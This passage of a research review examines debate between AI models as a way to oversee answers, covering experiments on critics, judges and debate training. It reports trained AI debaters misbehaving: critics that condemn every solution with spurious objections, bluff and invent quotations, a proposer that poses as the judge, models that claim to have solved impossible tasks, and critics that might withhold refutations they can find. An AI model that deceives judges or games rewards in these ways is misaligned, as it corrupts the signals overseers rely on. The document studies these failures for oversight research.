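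The update adds competition mathematics and reports that debate helped in five of eight cases. In one of the five, the gpt-oss judge on mathematics scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, on a scale that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally. But it scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. The proposer's further arguments had misled the judge, and debate did no better than leaving them out.

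When a critic was wrong, it had usually approved a wrong answer rather than objected to a right one, and the judge often agreed with it. In the large Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably account for part of this drop, since they mislead both models. Even so, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's view without checking the solution themselves, although they had been told to check it.

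The results are limited evidence about refutation because the critic was free to agree. Its bare "I disagree" is therefore informative and can help a judge who doesn't understand the flaw. In a zero-sum debate, the critic isn't free to agree, so the judge has to rely on its reasons, and a critic that has noticed the error but can't explain it has no refutation to offer.

A critic that approves a wrong answer may still have noticed the flaw. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models sometimes recognise that a task can't be done and then claim to have solved it. A developer therefore can't tell from the verdict alone whether the critic missed the flaw or failed to mention it.

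Adding rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' verdicts, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. That may not hold in training, where later speeches could give the debaters useful practice. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier comparison of debate and consultancy, also cautioned that it provided no direct evidence about training.

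### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

In most debate experiments, researchers assign one debater the wrong answer and call this lying, whether or not the model believes that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, tested the effect of belief directly. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

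All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when they asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent.

The win rates only weakly support the claim. The questions have no agreed answers, so a debater arguing against its beliefs wasn't necessarily defending something false. The judge may also have shared the debaters' beliefs. When both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even as the debaters changed. If models tend to agree about moral dilemmas, a debater defending its own belief will often be defending the judge's too. And a model that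 believes a falsehood would have the advantage of arguing for its beliefs, even though the falsehood is a lie in the sense used here.

When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. A critic that replies to a proposer speaks second, so it may win some debates without refuting the proposer.

### Whether judges credit the right argument

The judge may not accept a good argument from the honest side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people and AI models as judges of the same debates. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as mirror life, and another copy argued for a false one. They had three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between the statements before and after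 reading the debate.

Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect. Even with debate, more than two in five judges chose the false statement after reading a strong model's case for the true one. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges without an assigned opinion varied widely:

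| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, began with the right answer on most questions and ended slightly below chance. The same debates that improved GPT-5.2's accuracy reduced Gemma's by 25 percentage points. More samples from the honest debater might produce an argument that Gemma accepts, but GPT-5.2, a better judge, improved without them.

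The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a false belief about the topic. In this condition, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These judges may have resisted the true argument partly because they were following their instructions, so a judge with a false belief of its own would probably be easier to persuade than these results suggest.

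Carro and colleagues recorded whether judges picked the true statement, but not whether the honest debater had exposed the flaw in the false one, so the experiment doesn't show how often judges rejected a real refutation. In some debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater may never have found a decisive point. To distinguish these cases from rejected refutations, a researcher would have to mark which transcripts contain a refutation and measure the judge's accuracy on those alone.

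The refutation rate counts only objections that the judge accepts, so during training the difference between judges like GPT-5.2 and Gemma could matter as much as the critic's own ability.

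## What experiments on trained debaters show

If proposers keep the lies that their critics can't refute, debate training should have three observable effects. Some wrong answers should keep winning, specifically those for which the critic samples no refutation. The critic should stop improving while those answers remain. Accuracy should also fall where the judge finds an unrefuted lie more convincing than the truth, even if the proposer's win rate holds steady.

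None of these signs is conclusive on its own, and neither is a steady win rate. A critic also stops improving if the judge ignores good objections, and accuracy can also fall because the critic has learned to lie and true answers lose as often as false ones. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check whether any of the critic's replies contained a refutation and how the judge responded to it.

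In an early experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate short stories that the judge couldn't read. The training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. But they assigned each debater a side, so the experiment couldn't show which answers a proposer learns to give. Three studies from 2026 let the proposer choose its own answer.

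### Picking the best of many critiques

In the experiments by Arcadia Alignment, each debater chose from a fixed pool of samples, so the method can only sharpen the model's existing distribution. The pool held 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The debaters in the main experiment were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model that answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning, and its probability of "yes" was the proposer's score. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs). Sonnet solved each question in one to four of eight attempts.

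Without a critic, picking the solution that the judge scored highest out of up to 20 lowered accuracy on the programming questions but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a single, unselected critique lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on programming and Lean. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques instead made no further measurable difference on any of the three sets. A rebuttal helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean.

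The null result is hard to interpret because picking from ten critiques would have made little difference if critics refuted almost every lie at the first attempt, or if they almost never did. It helps most between these extremes. If one critique in five refutes a given lie, ten critiques include a refutation 89% of the time, a gain of 69 percentage points over a single critique. If nine in ten refute it, the gain is only ten points, and if one in a thousand does, the gain is less than one point.

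The results seem mixed across the ten programming questions. Picking the best critique raised accuracy on five of them, and on those five the better critiques tended to contain a worked counterexample that the weaker ones lacked.

In one of these questions, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped tree with N branches of M vertices each, and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The program has to compute the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which gives the right answer for the sample input. Two critiques applied it to a tree with two branches of one vertex each, where it gives 6. One also derived 6 as the true average, called the formula right by accident, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The other gave 4 as the true average, and the proposer's chance fell to zero.

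The true average is 5, with one step to the first outer vertex and then an average of four to reach the other. The winning critique had found a real counterexample but got its value wrong, and the judge evidently didn't check it. A critique that made the same mistake about a correct formula might also have won.

On another programming question, picking the most damaging critique lowered accuracy. Part of the program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine that could make a given number of items. It used ternary search, which compares two options and discards part of the range, assuming that the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. The cost can have several low points because a factory can't buy part of a machine. The most damaging critique pointed this out, but its "concrete failing case" was one where, according to the critique itself, the program gave the right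 answer.

A real failing case needs only small numbers. Suppose one kind of machine makes four items and costs 3, another makes two items and costs 1, and the factory needs six items. Three of the cheaper machines would cost 3. The program calculates that buying one cheaper machine and one larger machine costs 4, while buying two cheaper machines and one larger machine costs 5. It then discards the option of buying three cheaper machines and returns 4. A judge could confirm this with a few sums, but Arcadia Alignment reports that even the best-of-ten critic could not compute a counterexample. This is the clearest case in the three studies of a critic failing to sample a short refutation that exists.

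A better critic might still be able to find the refutation. To save money, the researchers ran Sonnet without hidden reasoning. Its critiques often listed several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. A critic that could reason first might test small cases in private and report only the one that exposes the flaw.

The experiment was also too noisy to detect a small benefit from selecting critiques. Choosing among at most 20 solutions may not optimise the proposer enough for a better critic to matter, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether optimising the critic helps. A follow-up analysis compared two ways of using the same number of critiques. Averaging the judge's score over ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.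 Most of the benefit therefore came from reducing noise in the judge's score, which doesn't require finding a rare refutation.

### A critic that learned to lie

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another group used reinforcement learning to train both debaters, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, to argue about solutions to competition mathematics problems. In the main runs, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The proposer's accuracy rose during training. It stayed above that of a proposer with no critic and below that of a proposer rewarded according to the true answers.

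In the longer version of the game, the proposer answers the critique and the critic then speaks again. After about 50 training steps on this version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, typically calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof. It would even agree with the proposer in its first reply and then call the solution incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. This behaviour developed more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

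In this run, the critic lied and the proposer lacked a refutation. The objection "This proof is incomplete" fits any solution, so a critic that learns it on one problem can use it on all of them. The proposer has to show that its particular proof is complete and convince a judge who may not be able to follow it. The argument about sampled lies and missing refutations applies to either player, but here the critic had the advantage.

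Accuracy rose even though the judge was rejecting so many correct solutions, because training compared each solution with others to the same problem. Correct solutions only had to do better on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn more on average, so training favours them, but the signal is weaker. In a group of four correct and four wrong solutions, the judge would reject all eight about 60% of the time, and the proposer would learn nothing from the group.

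The experiment was small, with one run for each version of the game. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why the group made the problems artificially hard by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The spurious critiques are the more convincing result, because they appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic won.

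### Debate training with Gemini

Kenton and colleagues chose problems that neither the debaters nor the judge had mastered; the judge could solve about two-thirds of them on its own. On held-out problems, a proposer trained against the judge alone reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 74.7% when a critic was added and 77.3% when the true answers served as the reward. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on the true answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone at 99.87%, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single run.

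Debate made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy declined as training continued, but with one it stayed roughly level. A developer working on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak accuracy is more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

In the transcripts from training without a critic, the proposer learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or as its opponent. These remarks appeared about 90% of the time once training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The proposer didn't develop this habit when it trained with a critic. A trick that looks the same in every solution is unlikely to be a hard lie, because a critic that learns to expose it once can expose it everywhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate suppresses crude, repetitive deception, but weaker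 evidence about errors that differ from one problem to the next.

This result depended on limiting the critic's visible replies to 50, 100 or 150 words, though it could reason privately at any length. Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without the limit. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. It also raised more substantial objections, such as skipped steps. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

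Kenton and colleagues accept in principle that the critic may lie, because users will see only the proposer's first answer. They compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts are. But they call their own critic's objections perhaps the most pressing limitation of the work, because these mixed real criticism with crude attempts to sway the judge. Tolerating a dishonest critic is reasonable as long as its false objections don't hurt true answers more than false ones, but it means a developer can't use a critic's win rate to measure how many refutations it finds. The word limit also rules out a refutation that takes 300 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep the critic from explaining subtle errors.

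One experiment tested the effect of a worse judge by preventing the judge from reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Allowing the proposer a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and accuracy came close to that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help. Rebuttals seem to help most when the critic has many false objections that can persuade the judge.

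### The proposer that was told to lie

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it did, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. It then learned to ignore the instruction through reinforcement learning, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction.

This suggests that telling the truth was the easier way to win on these problems. It is weak evidence about refutations because the proposer recovered even without a critic, when only the judge could penalise its wrong answers. The model also knew how to solve many of the problems, so correct answers were readily available to it. Its lies were poor, with unexplained leaps and answers that contradicted its own working. A proposer that has found a persuasive lie has no such reason to give it up if the critic cannot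 sample a refutation. Kenton and colleagues call the prompt a relatively mild test and leave learned dishonesty to future work.

In a version with the weakened judge, the critic was also told to mislead by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. It kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts less accurate. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. As in the Qwen experiment, a proposer can learn from a judge that the critic often deceives.

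### Why the critic stopped improving

Both players can improve in self-play while the win rate stays steady, so Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. Accuracy levelled off when the proposer stopped improving, with about a quarter of its answers still wrong. The asymmetry predicts that a critic will stop improving while many wrong answers remain, but the researchers wanted to know whether this critic could do better.

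The proposer was frozen and only the critic was trained, using the true answers in two ways. In one version, the critic was rewarded for correctly stating whether the solution was right. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its reply. The critic learned the first task reasonably well but made only slow progress on the second.

The critic's ability to recognise wrong answers was therefore not what limited it. Elasky and colleagues had seen a similar gap without any training, when some judges made poor use of a critic that could classify answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judge may have stuck too firmly to its initial answer or been too inconsistent to provide a clear reward, either of which would make the judge the bottleneck.

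The judge's inconsistency alone could slow learning considerably. When the judge votes eight times, as in the main experiment, and is close to evenly split, the share of votes typically varies by about 18 percentage points by chance. This makes a critique that raises the judge's chance of a correct verdict by 10 points hard to distinguish from one that has no effect. Comparing the two reliably would take around 25 samples of each.

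Progress could have been just as slow if the critic had no refutation to sample. A critic can classify a solution by solving the problem privately and comparing answers, but to convince the judge it has to explain the error. A critic that knows the answer is 42 may still be unable to say where a solution that ends in 41 went wrong. The rules made this harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Exposing a bad step wasn't enough by itself, since a solution can contain one and still end with the right number.

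The judge is more likely the cause, because a critic that can solve the problem could present its own solution instead of finding the error. But Kenton and colleagues leave the cause open and didn't analyse these transcripts in detail. Showing the judge expert-written refutations would help to settle the question, and a developer could do this with planted flaws.

### Whether a critic needs training at all

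Arcadia Alignment appears to disagree with Kenton and colleagues about the value of a trained critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the two players have to train together.

The amount of pressure on the proposer may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions favours those that happen to withstand a fixed critic, but it can't teach the proposer which errors that critic misses. A long training run can teach this, and a frozen critic then no longer constrains the proposer. *RLAC* (2025) describes a similar problem in code generation, where a fixed reward model became less reliable as the generator's programs grew less like the reward model's training data. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also suspect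 that optimising the critic may matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit a prompted critic. Since the two groups used different models, judges and tasks, this explanation remains a guess.

Joint training doesn't guarantee that the critic learns the right things. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their problems, performance on new problems fell sharply with training against the true answers, but less with training against the judge. They attribute this to the judge making the same exploitable mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one.

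This bears on the main objection to the asymmetry, that shared weights let a critic carry skills from easy lies to hard ones. Skills do carry over, but methods of fooling the judge may carry over more easily than methods of finding flaws. A critic that has learned to write in capitals can do so about any solution, but after learning to spot a sign error it still has to find the next error. The measurements were of proposers, so applying them to critics is an extrapolation, although the Qwen critic's all-purpose objections fit this pattern well.

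### Training models to find counterexamples

Debate experiments mix up finding a refutation with persuading a judge. Several groups have trained models to find counterexamples that a program can check, which removes the judge. Zouak and colleagues report how often their four-billion-parameter model disproved 201 false conjectures before and after training:

| Stage of training | Success in one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
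|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 49% |
| After imitating worked counterexamples | 35% | 64% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 50% | 68% |

Much of the original model's trouble was formatting, since 55% of its replies left out the marker that the checking program looked for. Imitation fixed this, so it is fairer to judge reinforcement learning against the model after imitation. By that comparison, success in one attempt rose by 15 percentage points, but success within eight attempts rose by only four, and the four-point gain is within the margin of error. This looks like sharpening, since the model mostly became more reliable at finding counterexamples that it could already sample. However, eight attempts are too few to show what happened to counterexamples with a probability of one in a thousand or less.

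The imitation stage stopped the model from recognising true theorems and led it to call 70% of them false when asked directly. One of these was the theorem that a uniformly convergent sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit. As a counterexample, the model offered the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, whose limit jumps at 1. This is a standard textbook example, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because the functions don't converge uniformly.

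Reinforcement learning repaired this, but how much depended on the reward. One version gave partial credit for a counterexample that met some of the conditions. The other gave credit only for success, and a wrong counterexample scored no higher than admitting to having none. The two trained models disproved about the same number of false conjectures. But under the prompt used in training, the model trained with partial credit recognised only 34% of true theorems, compared with 65% for the other. The reward for a critic in a zero-sum debate is closer to partial credit, because a vague objection may win a few of the judge's votes while a concession wins none.

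Program testing provides the most direct evidence that missing refutations can stall training. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that expose faulty programs. A test earned a reward only if it gave the correct output for some input and the faulty program produced a different output. When they used this reward from the start, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost no reward for a long time.

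The researchers solved this by starting with an easier task. For the first 200 steps, the model earned a reward for any new test whose output was correct, whether or not it exposed a fault. Once about three-quarters of its tests met this standard, they began to require counterexamples, and the model learned to produce them. The faulty programs came from the model's own recent attempts, as they would in self-play. The method relies on a correct program to check each test against, which a debate on an open question wouldn't have.

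Xu and colleagues measure the benefit mainly by using the tests to choose among several candidate programs. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this method selected a correct program from 32 candidates on 43.0% of LiveCodeBench problems before training and 48.8% after. Some of this gain came from better programs, since training also raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 28.6% to 37.0%.

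They also prove a limit on how often this method chooses wrongly. Let N be the number of candidate programs and K the number of independent tests. Let α be the share of tests that state a wrong output, and δ the share that expose the faulty program that is hardest to expose. If at least one candidate is correct and δ is greater than α, then

probability of choosing a faulty program ≤ (N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

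With 16 programs, δ at 30% and α at 10%, lowering this limit to 5% takes about 290 tests. The guarantee depends on the faulty program that is hardest to refute, however easy the rest are. If only one test in 100,000 exposes that program, false alarms must be even rarer for the guarantee to apply. The same concern arises in debate, because a judge who hears many false objections has little reason to believe the rare true one.

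Other projects also help the model produce its first useful refutations. *ExecCritic* (2026) first uses examples that the model didn't produce to teach it to write tests, then rewards tests that separate correct repairs from incorrect ones. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, reward a counterexample when it helps the model repair a failed proof that a program is correct. They also order the repairs so that the model starts with the parts of a proof that other parts depend on. Neither project's success comes from reinforcement learning on the base model's samples alone.

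Learning to solve problems doesn't necessarily teach a model to check solutions. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct repairs raised single-attempt success from 35.2% to 39.6%, but raised the precision of the model's verification only from 26.8% to 28.5%. Adding rewards for verification raised that precision to 41.7%. In the other direction, *Critique-Coder* (2025) reports that training only on critiques produced a worse problem-solver than ordinary reinforcement learning, although mixing the two worked better than either alone. Some skill transfers between the roles, but a developer can't assume that a stronger proposer will be an equally strong critic.

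When a model trains with a critic, the errors that remain tend to be the ones the critic is bad at catching. *ExecuCritic* (2026) compares the bugs left in programs after training with and without a critic. The critic reduced all seven types of bug, but it reduced faulty imports, crashes and numerical errors the most, and it also flagged these most reliably. The researchers saw no reward hacking, plausibly because running the program, rather than a judge's opinion, determined whether the critic was right. *ATGen* (2025) shows that a weak critic can stall its opponent's training. When a less capable generator wrote the tests, the program-writing model soon mastered the easy parts of the reward and then stopped improving, because the tests no longer exposed its mistakes.

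Published figures for how often models find refutations before and after reinforcement learning are scarce, and those from Zouak and colleagues cover at most eight attempts, with a program as the judge. None of the three debate studies reports the refutation rate for the wrong answers that still win at the end of training. To measure it, researchers could collect those answers, sample thousands of critiques of each from the model before and after training, and have experts mark the critiques that expose a real flaw. They could then show the marked critiques to the judge to find out how many of the wrong answers lacked a refutation and how many won because the judge had rejected one.

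## When the asymmetry favours the honest debater

The hard lies in the earlier calculations each had one flaw and faced one critique. Many lies are easier to refute than these. A false answer may contain several errors, or the liar may have to defend it with more false statements. The honest debater can then win without sampling any particular rare refutation.

### Lies with many flaws

A critic needs only one flaw to show that a program is faulty. Suppose a program has 20 independent flaws, and one reply exposes any given flaw with a probability of 1%. The chance that a reply exposes at least one of them is

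1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Over 16 replies it is 96%, compared with 15% for a program with one such flaw. The honest debater almost always refutes the lie, even though each flaw is hard to find.

Extra flaws help the critic only in proportion to their number. If the critic has a 1 in 100,000 chance per reply of pointing out any given flaw, it needs about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of success when the answer has one flaw. With 20 flaws it needs about 15,000, which is still more than a training run would sample for one answer.

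The flaws may also not be independent. Suppose the program repeats Bentley's midpoint calculation in 20 places. A critic can expose all 20 flaws if it considers very long lists, and will otherwise expose none. If it considers them in 1% of its replies, the refutation rate is 1%, the same as for a single flaw.

Training also removes the lies with many flaws first. Suppose nine lies in ten have 20 independent flaws and the tenth has one. After sixteen replies to each lie, about 4% of the first kind and 85% of the second remain unrefuted, so single-flaw lies go from 10% of all lies to 70% of those remaining. More capable proposers may produce single-flaw lies more often. Elasky and colleagues cite an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to critique but are also better critics. Whether the refutation rate rises or falls with model size depends on which effect is larger.

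A debate's rules can force a liar to make many errors. Suppose the judge accepts only arguments whose conclusion would stand even if any 1% of the steps were wrong. A false conclusion resting on 2,000 steps then requires more than 20 wrong steps, though a single misconception could cause them all. Prover–estimator debate uses a similar requirement, stability, which excludes true answers that have no stable argument.

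### Questioning a liar over several rounds

If a liar has an 80% chance of getting through each round of questions, its chance of getting through ten rounds is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The critic can expose the liar through any of the ten answers, without having to refute the original claim.

True answers sometimes fail too, because the honest debater or the judge makes mistakes. If true answers survive each round 95% of the time, the gap between their survival rate and that of lies grows from 15 percentage points after one round to about 50 after nine. The gap then shrinks, because few lies are left to catch while true answers keep failing.

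The calculation assumes that every lie is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half of all lies get through a round 99% of the time and the other half 61% of the time. The average in the first round is still 80%, but 46% of lies now get through all ten rounds. Nearly all of these belong to the resilient half, so training would favour that half.

A liar can also give answers that are convincing individually but inconsistent with each other. Buhl and colleagues describe a debater who defines a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next. The argument looks valid to a judge who sees only the last subclaim. Protocols with cross-examination penalise such inconsistencies, but prover–estimator debate does not. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol can combine the two.

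The experiments so far provide little evidence about long questioning. Elasky and colleagues ran debates with two rounds of simultaneous speeches, so each side could respond to the other only once, and removing that response made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues tested a longer game, but gave the extra turn to the proposer, so the critic still spoke only once. That turn helped when the judge was weak, though not in an entirely reassuring way. The judge focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttals, but the proposer filled them with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic.

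Arcadia Alignment checked whether longer debates help only because the models write more. Its researchers gave a proposer with no critic a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. The method can't easily be extended to more rounds, because it samples replies to every reply. Adding 20 critic replies to each rebuttal would take another million calls per question, or about $9,500 at the price the researchers paid. Reinforcement learning avoids this by following one line of debate at a time.

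### When the model's usual answer is true

A model can be wrong most of the time and still give the true answer more often than any single wrong answer. Suppose it gives the true answer 30% of the time and each of 70 wrong answers 1% of the time. Training that concentrates probability on the most common answer will then make the true answer more likely. If instead 40% of the model's answers repeat one misconception, the same training will reinforce that misconception.

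A simple model of this kind of sharpening raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The true answer's probability changes as follows:

| | Base model | Squared | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors, 1% each | 30% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| One misconception at 40%, other errors 1% each | 30% | 36% | 5% |

Majority voting, which samples many answers and returns the most common one, relies on the same effect. Label-free reinforcement learning rewards each response whose answer matches the majority of its group. Both work well when errors are scattered. With the misconception in the table, however, extra sampling makes the result worse. A vote among 40 samples picks the misconception about three times in four, and a vote among 400 picks it more than 99% of the time.

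Models make both scattered errors and errors that repeat the same few answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave scattered wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, but it always counted 2 or 3 Ds in DEEPSEEK, so a vote among its answers could not have produced the right count, 1.

In a debate, a critic that can't find the flaw can still point to scattered errors as a reason for doubt. It can't do this with a shared misconception, because the proposer repeats the same answer.

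The judge may share the misconception too. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data. If a judge works out its own answer and makes the same mistake as the proposer, its work will seem to confirm the lie. Averaging eight votes from that judge, as they did, reduces random variation but doesn't remove the shared mistake. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect judges' random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones.

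Using different judges may reduce errors that copies of one judge would share. If eleven judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 75% of the time, but if they all share a blind spot, the majority is no better than one judge. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and others suggesting that diverse juries may reduce the risk from systematic judge errors, but add that researchers have hardly tested debate with several judges.

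### Lies that the model represents as false

If a model represents a statement as false, the weights that the proposer and critic share may also contain the reason it is false. A model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can argue for Sydney as the proposer, but as the critic it can name Canberra. The shared weights don't help the critic in this way when the model doesn't recognise an error, as Bentley didn't recognise his.

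Sometimes the knowledge needed to refute a lie is in the proposer's private reasoning rather than in the model's weights. A proposer might work out a correct proof in private and then change a sign in step four. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained couldn't see the proposer's private reasoning, so they would have to find the wrong sign as if someone else had written the proof. Showing a critic the reasoning would reveal where the error is. But training would then penalise proposers that write down their plans to lie, and they might learn to lie without writing them down.

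The evidence is indirect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for their own beliefs, and the proposers that Kenton and colleagues told to lie learned to stop lying. Neither result shows that a critic can find the flaw in a lie it recognises.

If shared knowledge does help, debate training should remove deliberate deception faster than errors the model does not recognise. That would improve safety even if many mistakes remained. However, a critic that can recognise a lie can also withhold the refutation, so exploration hacking is possible in the cases where the critic is most likely to be able to produce one.

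### Who has the burden of proof

A judge who rejects unsupported claims can defeat a hard lie without hearing a refutation. If asked whether Bentley's program is correct, such a judge would require an argument that covers every list Java can store. The judge would reject a proof that ignores the upper limit on whole numbers, even if nobody had found a list that breaks the program.

The same standard helps a lying critic, who only has to make good support look inadequate. The critic that called every solution incomplete won this way.

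Elasky and colleagues give a reason to put the burden of proof on the proposer. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where a critic helped, the judge's rate of wrongly accepting answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and its rate of wrongly rejecting them hardly changed.

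Withheld rewards still matter if the judge rejects nearly everything. Suppose a strict judge accepts 50% of true answers and 20% of hard lies. With the earlier KL penalty and β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds of a true answer over a hard lie by e¹⁵, or about three million. If a lying critic cuts the acceptance rates to 10% and 4%, this factor falls to e³, or about 20. True answers keep their advantage, but training needs many more samples to learn from it.

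The burden also depends on how the judge's votes are turned into a reward. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic often complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Because the reward was the average vote, those few votes still earned the critic a small reward.

Suppose such a complaint has a 25% chance of winning each vote, while a real refutation has a 75% chance. Averaging the votes gives the refutation three times as much reward. If the critic were rewarded only for winning at least five of the eight votes, the complaint would be rewarded 3% of the time and the refutation 89% of the time, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. But a real refutation that the critic explains badly might also win only a quarter of the votes. The critic would then rarely be rewarded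 for it, and would get little help in learning to explain it better.

Kenton and colleagues tried changing what the judge had to decide and what information it had, but neither change worked. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic. In another experiment, with no critic, they asked the proposer to set out its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than without this format and then fell quickly. They suspect that following the format left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

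### More samples and more claims

The simplest way to find rare refutations is to sample more critiques. In Arcadia Alignment's test, picking the best of ten made no measurable difference. Ten is far too few for hard lies, but a developer can sample more replies to those lies than to the easy ones. In the earlier example with 95 easy lies and five hard ones, 128 replies to each lie eliminate nearly all the easy ones. Sampling 300,000 replies to each of the five hard lies that remain takes 1.5 million replies, compared with 30 million for all 100. At Arcadia Alignment's average price, the cost falls from about $290,000 to $14,000 per question. That is still too much for routine training, but a developer could afford it for a few important answers.

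A critic can also make more claims in each reply. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to help people review code. They found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also trivial complaints and invented bugs.

Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious. Its claims were more often true, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues think training it with less computing power may also have contributed. They made up for the lost thoroughness with a search that repeatedly forced the critic to quote a passage of code and comment on it. The search compared 28 candidate critiques per program, using a learned score plus a bonus for each passage quoted. Changing the bonus let them trade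 accuracy for thoroughness.

The best balance between finding real flaws and avoiding false claims is unclear, and debate makes the choice harder. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of identifying the flaw, ten claims have about a 40% chance of including it, but most of the ten will be wrong. The judges in Arcadia Alignment's experiments had reason to distrust a real flaw that came after several false ones.

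### Planting errors with known locations

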